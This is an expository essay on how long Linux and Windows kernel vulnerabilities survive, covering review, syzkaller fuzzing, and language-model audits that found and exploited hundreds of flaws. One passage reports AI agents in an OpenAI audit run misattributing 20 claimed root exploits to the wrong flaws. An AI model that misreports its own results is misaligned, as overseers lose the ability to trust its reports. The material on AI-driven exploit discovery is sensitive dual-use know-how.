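The lower averages in the last row do not mean that reviewers have become faster at finding vulnerabilities. Only 158 of Qu's records have a CVE number, and the dataset released by Pebblebed, which published her analysis, includes corrections to comments and build scripts. Ordinary users tend to notice a driver that crashes but rarely notice a missing check that matters only when someone sends hostile input.

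All four studies leave out the flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a kernel has 100 flaws, and developers fix 60 of them after two years on average. A study would report an average lifetime of two years, even if the other 40 stay in the code for decades. A short average can therefore mean either that people find flaws quickly or that they miss the difficult ones.

The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Alexopoulos and colleagues grouped flaws by the year they were fixed and found that, among flaws of known origin, lifetimes in Linux rose by about 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. A kernel developer had told Corbet in 2010 that old flaws were turning up because developers were fixing holes faster than they created them. If so, the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape as fewer new flaws were added, but across the projects studied it kept the same shape while its mean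 rose. The researchers therefore thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them.

Qu grouped bugs by the year in which they entered the code and found that lifetimes had instead fallen, from 9.9 years for bugs from 2010 to 0.8 years for those from 2022. She acknowledges that a bug from 2022 cannot yet have lasted ten years, and prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. That comparison has the same weakness, because it includes only bugs found so far. She counted 11,090 from 2022, and if another 3,000 turn up, the share will drop to 54%, her figure for 2018. The zero for 2010 probably means that few developers wrote "Fixes:" lines at the time. A reader who plotted Cook's data found that bugs were most often fixed in their first year.

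### Enough eyeballs

The best-known argument for trusting open-source code is Eric Raymond's 1990s maxim, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that with enough testers and developers, somebody will soon understand almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. Linux has more developers than nearly any other program, yet half of its recorded vulnerabilities took more than 3.7 years to fix. If readers concentrated on the most dangerous flaws, those should have been fixed sooner, but Cook's 34 high-severity flaws lasted longer than the less serious ones.

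The distribution of flaw lifetimes also counts against the maxim. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, *f*(*x*) = (1/*μ*)*e*^(−*x*/*μ*), where *μ* is the mean. Under this distribution, a flaw's chance of being discovered in the coming year does not depend on its age. For Linux, where the mean is 4.7 years, that chance is about 19% among flaws that someone eventually finds.

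One bug in Qu's data stayed in the kernel's public code for 19 years. A developer introduced it in August 2006 while fixing a deadlock in netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering code. The fix removed a line that released a connection record, so in one special case the kernel counted an extra user of the record and never freed it. A developer corrected the error in August 2025. Running one stress test in a loop reproduced the fault in about 20 minutes.

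Even someone who notices a flaw may not see how serious it is. In January 2024 a netfilter maintainer found that the code did not check whether the lengths of certain fields added up correctly. He added a check, and wrote that he had not managed to cause a crash without it. A year later a security researcher found a way to bypass his fix.

The data better fit a weaker version of the maxim, that bugs are removed sooner where people look harder for them. In Qu's figures, bugs last an average of 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, and 1.4 years in graphics drivers. They last 4.2 years in drivers for CAN, a network used in vehicles. Qu attributes the difference largely to automated testing, so it is weak evidence about the effect of human readers. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that 117 "super-reviewers" catch bugs nearly twice as fast as everyone else.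 Skill may matter more than the number of reviewers, or these people may work on code where bugs become apparent early.

### Reviewers in 2026

The number of people who can review kernel code has become a more pressing limit since AI models began to search existing code for flaws. Reports to the kernel's private security list have increased more than tenfold, from two or three a week two years ago to five to ten a day in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026).

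In May 2026 Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools, often on the same day, and maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that a fix already existed. He wanted reporters to treat bugs found with AI as public, because they cannot see each other's reports on a private list. He also wanted them to send a patch with each report. If several honest researchers find a flaw within a day, an attacker with the same tools can probably find it too.

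Ordinary review is under similar pressure. *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, as writing, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team handled for Linux 7.3, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. Handling them leaves less time for new code. If reviewers now miss more flaws as a result, studies of how long flaws survive will not show it for several years.

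Maintainers have responded by reducing their workload. Kroah-Hartman barred patches written by language models, except for genuine security fixes, from the staging area, which holds drivers that are not yet up to standard. In April the developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for obsolete hardware. Hardly anyone used those drivers, but maintainers had to investigate each defect that the tools found in them. Deleting such code also leaves attackers less code to exploit.

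The kernel developers also have access to several leading AI models, which they use to help review patches and filter out false reports. Qu's tests of VulnBERT, a smaller model she built to flag risky commits, suggest what to check when evaluating such reviewers. She trained it on commits up to 2023 and tested it on those from 2024. It flagged 92.2% of the commits known to have introduced a bug and 1.2% of the others, and she reports that 98.7% of its warnings were right. Those figures imply that about half of the test commits had introduced bugs. If one commit in twenty did, the same error rates would make about one warning in five false. The test also counts a commit as safe if nobody has found its bug yet, so it cannot measure how well the model detects flaws that human reviewers miss for years.

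## Continuous fuzzing with syzkaller and its limits

Running the code can reveal flaws that reviewers overlook. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. The main fuzzer for the Linux kernel is syzkaller, which Dmitry Vyukov and other engineers at Google have developed since 2015. Its inputs are short sequences of system calls, the kind of request Ana's editor makes to read a file.

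Older kernel fuzzers picked system calls at random and gave them random values of roughly the right type. *Syzkaller* (Vyukov, 2016) says that these fuzzers tended to find shallow bugs and that developers often could not reproduce the crashes. Vyukov's tool improves on them by using written descriptions of the calls and feedback about which code each sequence of calls has executed.

A description states what a system call needs and returns. syzkaller's *Syscall descriptions* shows that "open" returns a file descriptor, that "read" requires one, and that the byte count given to "read" is the length of the buffer. The fuzzer can therefore pass the result of "open" to "read". If it passed a random number instead, the number would almost never be a valid descriptor, and the kernel would reject the call before it reached any code worth testing.

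The feedback comes from KCOV, an option that developers enable when building a test kernel. Collabora's *Using syzkaller to detect programming bugs in Linux* (2020) lists it among the options that syzkaller needs. KCOV records each block of kernel code that a sequence executes. If a sequence reaches a block that no earlier sequence reached, syzkaller adds the new sequence to a collection called the corpus and later tries altered copies of it.

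Vyukov claims in his slides that this feedback turns an exponential problem into a linear one. Suppose a driver acts only on requests that begin with a certain four-byte value, and checks that value one byte at a time. Random guessing needs 256⁴ attempts on average, about 4.3 billion. With feedback, each correct byte leads to a new block of code, so the fuzzer saves that input and has to guess only the next byte. That takes 256 attempts per byte on average, or 1,024 in total. If the driver compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new code. KCOV can therefore also record the values in a comparison, and syzkaller copies the expected value into its input.

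### One call sequence through the loop

The webcam driver with the missing length check can serve as an example. Suppose a test kernel has that driver and a simulated webcam.

1. A manager program starts several virtual machines, so that a crash ends only one of them. Inside each, a small program called the executor runs one sequence at a time and returns the results, as the syzkaller documentation describes.
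2. The fuzzer generates three calls: open the webcam's device file, write 32 bytes to the descriptor, and close it.
3. KCOV shows that the sequence reached two functions of the driver for the first time. After repeating the run to check that this was not chance, syzkaller removes the closing call, which added nothing, and puts the other two in the corpus.
4. It then makes altered copies, with different bytes, extra calls or longer data. Most reach nothing new, and syzkaller discards them. One happens to contain the code for changing the picture format, which leads to the function that copies the request into a 64-byte space. This copy joins the corpus.
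5. A further change lengthens the request to 100 bytes. The driver copies all of them, and the last 36 overwrite the memory next to the space. An error detector in the kernel notices and prints a report that names the function.
6. The manager saves the report and replays the latest sequences to find the one responsible. It then removes calls and shortens the data for as long as the same crash recurs. What remains is one call to open the device and one to write 65 bytes. If possible, syzkaller converts this reproducer into a short C program, which a maintainer can run without the fuzzer.

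The fuzzer spends most of its time checking and shortening sequences it already has. In one 2025 run at a university laboratory, syzkaller used 44% of its 1.5 million executions to shorten sequences and 18% to confirm new coverage, according to the run's status page. Only 3,622 executions, about 0.2%, tried a sequence it had generated from scratch.

### How the kernel detects its own errors

In the fifth step, the overflow might have had no visible effect. The kernel could have carried on with 36 wrong bytes in its memory and crashed minutes later in unrelated code, or never crashed at all. A test oracle is the rule or tool that decides whether a run went wrong. Syzkaller's oracle is in the kernel. Nogikh (2023), in *Syzbot*, explains that the fuzzer only stresses the kernel and reads the reports the kernel prints.

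Four detectors produce many of these reports.

| Detector | Silent error | What triggers the report |
|---|---|---|
| KASAN | Code uses memory outside the block it asked for, or a block it has already released | The address lies in memory that KASAN has marked as forbidden |
| KMSAN | Code uses memory before anything has set its contents | A decision depends on those contents, or the kernel copies them out to a user program |
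| KCSAN | Two processors use the same data at once without coordination, and at least one changes it | A second access occurs while KCSAN is watching the first |
| lockdep | Two pieces of code could each wait forever for a lock that the other holds | One takes lock A and then B, and the other takes B and then A |

KASAN keeps one byte of notes for every eight bytes of kernel memory, and the compiler inserts code to check them before each access. It leaves a forbidden strip around each block, so accessing the 65th byte of the webcam request triggers a report immediately. It also delays the reuse of freed memory, because a late access would otherwise land in a new, valid block. KASAN can miss an error that jumps over the strip into another valid block.

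Lockdep can detect a possible deadlock before it happens. Suppose that saving a file locks the file and then the disk, while a disk check locks the disk and then the file. The two get stuck only if they run at almost the same moment, which may take years of ordinary use. Lockdep only has to observe each order once, and the two observations can be at different times.

All four detectors give a definite report of an error that nobody would otherwise have noticed, with its type and its location in the code. A program can therefore check millions of runs without a person looking at any of them, which is not possible for most of what a language model writes. The detectors slow the kernel and use extra memory, so developers normally use them in test kernels and ship kernels without them.

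### syzbot

In 2017 Google's engineers started syzbot, a service that builds the latest versions of Linux, continuously runs syzkaller on them and emails the results to maintainers. In November 2023 it ran 25 copies of syzkaller on 150 to 200 virtual machines.

When syzbot has a reproducer, it uses bisection to try to find the change that caused the bug. It takes a version that works and a later one that crashes, tests the version halfway between them, and repeats this with the half that contains the change. About 14 tests are enough to search 10,000 changes. The result may be wrong, because a reproducer may not trigger the bug every time or may trigger several bugs. Bisection may also point to a change that merely exposed an older bug.

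Maintainers can email a proposed fix to syzbot, which runs the reproducer against it. According to the syzkaller documentation, syzbot closes a fixed bug only when the fix has reached every version it tests. Until then, it adds similar-looking crashes to the same entry. Syzbot also closes some reports as obsolete when the crash has stopped occurring, so a closed report does not always mean the bug was fixed.

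In 2025, developers dealt with 42% of reports within 50 days when syzbot had identified the responsible change, and with 24% when it had not (Nogikh, 2025, *syzbot ci*). Knowing the change probably helps, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect because bugs that are easy to bisect are often easy to fix.

The totals vary with what people count. According to LWN, syzbot had reported about 4,000 bugs by 2021, and developers had fixed 3,000 of them. In November 2023 Nogikh gave totals of about 17,000 findings and more than 4,800 resolved cases. Syzbot had sent about 6,000 of those findings to the kernel mailing list. His total for December 2025 was more than 13,500 reported bugs. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) gives a rate of about 1,500 new findings a year. At that rate the 6,000 of 2023 would have grown to about 9,000 by the end of 2025, so the later total probably includes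 reports that the earlier one left out.

The public syzkaller bug list held 17,281 threads on May 15, 2026. This is not a count of distinct bugs, because the list mixes reports with patches and requests to test them, and one bug can have several threads.

Figures for individual parts of the kernel are easier to interpret. The ones below come from syzbot's *Monthly net report (Jul 2026)* on networking, *Monthly mm report (Jul 2026)* on memory management, and *Monthly bpf report (Jul 2026)* on BPF.

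| Part of the kernel, July 2026 | Fixed so far | Open | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | 1,759 | 56 | 29 |
| Memory management | 373 | 78 | 42 |
| BPF | 330 | 11 | 6 |

Networking developers had fixed 103 more bugs since January, when syzbot's *Monthly net report (Jan 2026)* listed 1,656 fixed and 101 open. The number of open bugs fell by less than it seems if the 101 includes low-priority bugs, which that report did not list separately.

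The dashboard reports coverage as the number of distinct places in the code that an instance has reached. On June 15, 2026, a syzbot instance for an Android kernel based on Linux 6.12 had reached 106,954, with 18,365 sequences in its corpus, after about 1.08 million executions in four and a half hours. In January, two instances for the older 5.10 kernel had reached 380,671 and 82,050, according to another syzbot page. These counts depend heavily on the configuration and the calls that each instance tests, and they do not show what fraction of the kernel was reached. The dashboard now also combines the coverage of all instances for a kernel, and *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, recommends using the combined coverage to find code that the fuzzer has not reached.

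High coverage would not show that the code is free of flaws either. In the webcam example, the faulty copying function first ran in the fourth step, with a request short enough to fit. From then on the function counted as covered, although its flaw had not yet caused an error.

### Code and errors that fuzzing misses

Much of a driver's code runs only when its device is present, and a virtual machine simulates only a few devices. Developers have also imitated USB hardware in software, so syzbot finds many bugs in drivers for USB cameras, television receivers and card readers. For most other hardware, somebody would have to write a simulation or test on the real device.

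Other code runs only after a long series of correct steps. A flaw might appear only when someone fills a file system, starts a repair and disconnects the disk halfway through. Coverage feedback doesn't help much with this, because the kernel may run the same code whether the file system is full or empty, and the feedback then won't lead the fuzzer to keep the sequence that filled it. *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026) acknowledges that fuzzing struggles to reach deep code even with exact descriptions and detailed feedback, and proposes using language models to help.

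Many kernel interfaces also lack a good description. According to the syzkaller documentation in December 2025, descriptions were still written by hand, and no fully automatic method existed. *KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) used a language model to write them. The model worked out from the kernel source which commands and data a driver or type of network connection accepts, then wrote a description. When syzkaller's checker rejected a description, the model used the error message to revise it. Fuzzing with the new descriptions found 24 previously unknown bugs, 11 of which received CVE numbers. Syzkaller's method could have found these bugs earlier, but it lacked descriptions of the necessary calls.

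Two other projects avoid parts of the problem. For KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, Nogikh and colleagues replaced random processor instructions inside the test machine, which soon break it, with meaningful commands. Their KFuzzTest project, still under review in December 2025, would let a fuzzer call a kernel function directly, without finding a sequence of system calls that leads to it.

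None of this helps with errors that the detectors cannot recognise. Suppose a developer reverses a condition in the permission check, so that any user can open Ana's private file. The kernel finds the file, copies the right number of bytes into valid memory and returns normally. There is no overflow, race or deadlock, so syzkaller records a successful run. To catch the mistake, someone would have to write another oracle that specifies which user may read which file. Developers do add assertions that print a warning when a condition that should always hold fails, but these catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated.

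Syzkaller can take months to find even the bugs it can detect. Among the bugs it found in current kernels, the median time to discovery was 51 days, and a quarter took more than 291 days, according to Nogikh. Developers fixed 52% of the bugs that took less than a week to find, but only 24% of those that took more than a year. By then, the developer who introduced the bug may have moved on to other work.

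His team therefore began to fuzz patches before maintainers accept them. The service, syzbot ci, monitors mailing lists, builds the kernel with and without a proposed set of patches, and starts from sequences in the corpus that reach the changed functions. It reports a crash only if the unpatched kernel runs the same sequence three times without crashing. A full test takes three hours, but the service stops after 30 minutes if it hasn't reached any of the changed code. Between August and early December 2025 it reported 105 findings. For about 13% of patch sets, it could not identify the kernel version they belonged to.

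Years of fuzzing have clearly not found every bug in the Linux kernel. The 19-year-old netfilter bug in Qu's data remained in the kernel through syzbot's first eight years, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that an AI model had flagged hundreds of potential security issues there.

### Reports that stay unfixed

A bug report improves the kernel only if someone acts on it. In 2019, Eric Biggers sorted the open reports by subsystem and likely importance (*Open syzbot reports by kernel subsystem*) so that maintainers would not have to search through some 500 bugs to find their own. Syzbot has since taken over this sorting, and it also labels reports by priority and sends monthly reminders.

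Maintainers still disagree about how much the reports matter. Tso (2026), in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, wrote that most of the reports he sees require root privileges or a maliciously corrupted file system that someone mounts without checking it first. Neither he nor the managers who pay for the work include such attacks in their threat model, and he does not support the goal of reducing open reports to zero. His position is close to the kernel's published threat model, which excludes anything root can already do. But his experience is mainly with file systems, so a networking developer may see a different mix.

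Tetsuo Handa had complained in the same discussion that maintainers ignore even finished patches for bugs that syzbot found. Handa (2026) replied to Tso that an unimportant bug in one module can prevent syzbot from discovering critical bugs in others. A crash ends the run, so the fuzzer rarely tests code that would run after a bug it keeps hitting. One open memory-management bug had accounted for 29,106 crashes by July 2026, which supports Handa's argument for fixing at least the most frequent bugs, including those that no attacker could use.

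A syzbot report's title can also make a bug look less serious than it is, because the report describes the first error the kernel detected. If that error is a read from freed memory, a maintainer may take it for a minor fault, but the kernel might later use the value it read as the address for a write. An attacker who controls the value could then choose which part of the kernel's memory to overwrite.

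Xiaochen Zou and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, built a tool called SyzScope to look for such consequences. It lets the kernel continue past the first error, tries variations of the reproducer, and uses symbolic execution, which treats values an attacker could control as unknowns and works out what they could lead to. In their 2022 paper, they applied it to more than a thousand syzbot bugs that appeared low-risk. They found that 183 of them, more than 15%, had a high-risk effect, such as writing to an address of the attacker's choice or redirecting the kernel to other code. They did not build a complete attack for each, so the 183 are dangerous starting points rather than proven attacks. Even so, a maintainer who sets aside every report with a harmless-looking title will probably miss some serious vulnerabilities.

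Google's engineers now use AI to shorten the queue. According to *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server*, language models on syzbot assess KCSAN and KASAN reports and draft patches. People review each draft before it goes to the maintainers. This saves developers from writing simple fixes, but maintainers still have to judge the patches, and reviewers were already short of time.

### Fuzzing Windows

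Microsoft also fuzzes Windows but publishes much less about it. The most detailed account is of SAGE, a tool that ran continuously from 2008 on more than a hundred machines. SAGE records the conditions an input meets as a program runs, reverses one of them and uses a mathematical solver to compute an input that takes the other path. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2012), in *SAGE*, credit the tool with about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Those tests mainly covered programs that read files, such as images and documents, so they are weak evidence about the kernel.

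In 2023 Microsoft announced that it had built its own version of KASAN for the Windows kernel. But Microsoft has no public counterpart to syzbot's dashboard, so outsiders don't know how many kernel bugs its fuzzers find, how many of those bugs remain open, or how much of the code the fuzzers reach.

Outside researchers can also fuzz Windows, and syzkaller's *Tech talks* lists a 2020 presentation on doing so at BlueHatIL, a Microsoft security conference. Without the kernel's source, however, they cannot add KASAN or KCOV to it. They can measure coverage with the processor's own tracing functions, but to detect bugs they rely on crashes and on the checks that Microsoft supplies with Windows. They may therefore miss a silent overflow that a Linux test kernel would report.

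### The chance of another new crash

A long fuzzing campaign also provides some evidence about bugs that it has not found. Marcel Böhme, who studies software testing, adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how much their samples have missed. He treats each run of the fuzzer as a sample and each type of crash as a species. If *f*₁ crash types have occurred exactly once in *n* runs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new type is

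*P*(new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

To see why, suppose that any one of the *n* runs had come last. It would have shown a new crash type only if that type occurred exactly once in all *n* runs, which is true of *f*₁ of them.

Suppose, for example, that 2 million runs have produced 40 types of crash, 8 of them exactly once. The chance that the next run shows a new type is then about 8 in 2 million, or 1 in 250,000. At 250,000 runs an hour, close to the Android instance's speed in June 2026, the engineers should expect a new type about once an hour and have good reason to continue. Crash types seen only once are common in practice. In late September 2026, syzbot's *syz dungeon* listed dozens of them among recent Linux bugs, most without a reproducer.

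The formula assumes that all runs are random draws from the same distribution, but syzkaller changes what it tries whenever it adds to its corpus. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators of this kind substantially understate the risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. As the corpus grows, the fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a given bug, and past runs do not reflect that increase.

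Even a better estimator would cover only the flaws that this fuzzer can find with its present descriptions, simulated devices and detectors. The reversed permission check never causes a crash, so it adds nothing to *f*₁ after any number of runs, and neither does a flaw in a driver whose device the virtual machine lacks. A low chance of finding a new flaw in each run also doesn't mean that few flaws remain. A thousand flaws, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in a run, would together add only one in a billion to that chance. An attacker could still find one of them by reading the code.

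## Systematic audits of what review and fuzzing had missed

Until recently, searching a large part of a kernel for flaws took more expert time than anyone would pay for. Language models have made it much cheaper, and since 2025 researchers and companies have used them to audit chosen parts of both kernels for vulnerabilities. These audits also test review and fuzzing, because any old flaw they find in code that developers have reviewed and fuzzed for years is one that those methods missed.

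An audit's quality depends on its recall, which is the share of existing flaws it finds, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of its reports that are wrong. The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to measure by checking each report, but recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real kernel.

### The first searches with language models

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel, and found a flaw by hand in its client login code. Under certain conditions, that code frees the user's record while other code can still use it. Understanding the flaw requires reading about 3,300 lines of code.

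In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using this flaw to test OpenAI's model o3. He gave the model those 3,300 lines and a short description of ksmbd, told it to look for memory used after being freed, and repeated the request 100 times. The model reported the flaw in 8 runs and found nothing wrong in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be chance.

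An 8% success rate is still useful because a program can repeat the search. If the runs are independent, 30 of them have a 92% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Someone then has to pick out the two or three correct reports from about eight false ones.

Heelan next gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines. Only one run in 100 found the known flaw, but another report described a similar flaw he had not known about. When one connection logs off, ksmbd releases the user record even if a second connection to the same session is still using it. Heelan realised from this report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was incomplete, a problem already described in some of o3's earlier reports. He put the ratio of useful to useless reports in this experiment at about 1 to 50.

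In this test, Heelan made the model's task easier by choosing code he knew to be faulty and saying what kind of error to look for. In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave much less help. He used a 12-line script to go through the kernel's source files and prompt Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities as if it were taking part in a hacking contest. One of the flaws he found this way was 23 years old, and Syzbot had not caught it in more than eight years of operation.

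Anthropic soon reported that many of the flaws found by its model Mythos Preview were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Cases like these are poor evidence of how many flaws survive for decades, because people report the striking finds and rarely say how much code they searched without finding anything. A case study in Kroah-Hartman's slides does give totals: 108 verified critical findings from 200 targets, in three days and for $10,000. He doesn't name the software, however, so the figures are more useful for estimating the price of a search than for assessing Linux.

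### Planted flaws and known flaws

Testers can measure recall by searching code whose flaws they already know. Microsoft did this with MDASH, an auditing system that its *Defense at AI speed* introduced in May 2026. MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on the results. Some agents read code and report suspected flaws, and others argue for and against each report. The system then merges duplicate reports and, where it can, constructs an input that triggers the flaw.

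For the first test, Microsoft used StorageDrive, a sample driver with 21 deliberate flaws that it gives to applicants for security research jobs. Microsoft has never published the driver, so a model is unlikely to have seen it in training. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms.

A planted-flaw test is useful because the tester has a complete list of the planted flaws, but it is limited because people choose them. An interview exercise has to contain mistakes that a good applicant can find in a reasonable time, whereas the flaws left in a reviewed kernel are the ones that good reviewers missed. The sample is also small, so even for flaws of the same difficulty, finding all 21 rules out only a recall below about 87% at the 95% confidence level.

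The second test used real vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security team had confirmed over five years in two kernel components. Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of the components, from before the fixes, to see whether it would find the vulnerabilities again. It found 27 of 28 cases (96%) in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all 7 in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. The same calculation gives lower limits of about 84% for clfs.sys and 65% for tcpip.sys.

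A tool may find a much larger share of known flaws than of unknown ones, because the known flaws are those that people have managed to find. Suppose a component has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. People have found 45 of the easy flaws and 5 of the hard ones, so 50 are known. A new tool finds all the easy flaws and one in five of the hard ones, regardless of which are already known.

| | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Recall |
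|---|---|---|---|
| 50 known flaws | 45 of 45 | 1 of 5 | 92% |
| 50 unknown flaws | 5 of 5 | 9 of 45 | 28% |

The tester can measure only the first row. The result is accurate for the known flaws, but someone who applied it to the unknown ones would expect the tool to leave 4, and it actually leaves 36.

MDASH may also have had an advantage on the old cases. Microsoft built its agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, and engineers wrote an extension that constructs test files for clfs.sys. If that work drew on any of the 35 cases in the test, MDASH was built with some information about the flaws it was being tested on. Microsoft warns that the result does not predict that MDASH will find the next 38 flaws in clfs.sys at the same rate, and considers MDASH's new discoveries a better guide to its future performance.

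There were 16 such flaws in Windows networking and authentication code. Microsoft published them with its May updates, although it had fixed two in April. It rated four as critical because an attacker could use them to run code over a network. One of the critical flaws involved six source files, so a reviewer reading a change to any one of those files would have had little chance of noticing it. Ten of the 16 were in tcpip.sys, compared with seven in the five years of old cases on which MDASH had just scored 100%.

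### OpenAI's search of Linux in October 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported an audit that covered a stated amount of Linux code. The model was a new one for security work, which ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies as GPT-6 Cyber. The fullest accounts of the October run are Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* and, in Chinese, IT之家's *OpenAI 扫描 Linux 内核发现 948 个可提权漏洞*. It went through these stages:

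1. A first group of agents selected code that matters for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. They chose 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines, some 7% of the kernel.
2. A second group read this code and, within 12 hours, reported 2,308 different suspected flaws. The search cost $316,500 in API credits, the price OpenAI charges for use of its models.
3. Further agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw inside an isolated virtual machine. After 30 hours they had reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%.
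4. For the most promising flaws, agents wrote exploits, programs that use a flaw to gain something. They ran these on a widely used version of Linux with its standard protections switched on. In 1,169 cases an ordinary user gained root access, and 291 other programs revealed protected information. This stage cost $775,900.
5. The agents drafted patches, and OpenAI counted exploits of the same underlying flaw once. That left 948 distinct local privilege escalations.

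Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* explains that OpenAI used the draft patches to group the exploits. The total therefore depends partly on how the agents wrote the patches, since one broad patch might cover two flaws that another developer would fix and count separately.

The whole run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. Those prizes were probably that high more because few people could find such flaws and write the exploits than because the flaws were rare.

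The fourth stage had a very good test oracle, because an ordinary user either becomes root or does not. Unlike KASAN, this check does not depend on a memory error, so it can also catch a logic error in the kernel that grants root access. It does not show which flaw the exploit used, though. In an early run, agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had reached root through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Those 20 had still broken the kernel's security, but relying on the agents' own reports would have meant attributing them to the wrong flaws. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

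According to OpenAI, most of the 584 suspected flaws that agents could not reproduce needed special privileges, difficult timing or other particular conditions, and only 3.1% came from a mistaken analysis. That means about 72 mistakes if the percentage refers to all 2,308 reports, or about 18 if it refers to the 584, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* has it. Either would be far fewer than Kroah-Hartman's experience suggests. In his slides, he put even the best models' error rate at a quarter, but he was describing models in general, while OpenAI was assessing its own.

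### What maintainers have confirmed

All of these figures come from a company that sells access to the model, and TechRadar thought the company's report read partly like marketing. OpenAI says its security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers. Ten days after the run began, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main Linux source and were preparing patches for 43 more. Another 299 had been publicly reported or were being publicly discussed. The remaining 545, more than half, were in none of these groups.

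A fix in the main source is the best outside confirmation, because a maintainer had to accept it. But a maintainer can accept a patch as a correct bug fix without testing whether the bug leads to root. TechRadar also points out that some of the flaws were not new, so some of the 61 fixes may have come from other people's reports.

On November 8, according to ITPro, Torvalds wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". He was not assessing OpenAI's total of 948, and the press accounts report no assessment of it from any other maintainer. The existence of many serious flaws is well supported, but the exact count still rests mainly on OpenAI's own checks.

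The patches needed several rounds of work. According to IT之家, the first drafts stopped the demonstrated attack, but some missed other forms of the same flaw. After OpenAI improved its instructions, some of the generated patches helped uncover faults in fixes that human experts had written. Heelan's incomplete fix was an early example of the same problem.

The agents had chosen code that ordinary users can reach, mostly through the same system calls that the fuzzer syzkaller tests. Syzkaller had therefore probably already run functions containing at least some of the 948 flaws without triggering the errors. The accounts do not give the flaws' ages, however. Some may have been only weeks old, and syzkaller often needs longer than that to find a bug.

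### How many flaws remain

OpenAI's figures of 948 flaws in 2.8 million lines work out to about one privilege escalation per 3,000 lines. If the count is right, the true density in the audited code is at least this high, because the count leaves out flaws that the agents missed or failed to write an exploit for.

This density should not be extended to the whole kernel, which at 40 million lines would give more than 13,000 such flaws. The agents selected the 7% because flaws there matter most, and much of the rest is code that an ordinary user cannot reach. The density is also hard to compare with that of other software. The seL4 proof uncovered about one defect per 60 lines, but that count included errors of every kind in a young program, and attackers may not have been able to use most of them.

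OpenAI's earlier searches are better evidence of how much one audit can miss. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the company's security programme had produced 24 privilege-escalation exploits for Linux and 8 demonstrations of leaked kernel addresses. TechRadar attributes the 24 exploits to GPT-5.5-Cyber. In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to run a search similar to the one in October.

| OpenAI's results for Linux, 2026 | Privilege escalations | API cost | Cost per flaw |
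|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in June | 24 exploits | – | – |
| July run | 166 distinct flaws | $513,700 | $3,095 |
| October run | 948 distinct flaws | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

The October run found 948 flaws, more than five times the 166 found in July, even though developers had had three months to fix flaws. Vulnerabilities in Linux typically last for years, so most of the 948 were probably already there in July. If so, the July run found fewer than one in five of the flaws that OpenAI now knows about. This is a rough estimate of recall on flaws that were unknown at the time, and it is far below the 96% and 100% that MDASH achieved on known ones. The gap has several possible causes, since the systems and kernels were different and the July run cost less than half as much. But the 166 flaws found in July were far from all there were, and nobody can yet rule out that the same is true of the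 948.

A method called capture-recapture could give a better estimate. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For flaws, the two catches are two separate searches of the same code. If the first search finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear in both, the estimated total is

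*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

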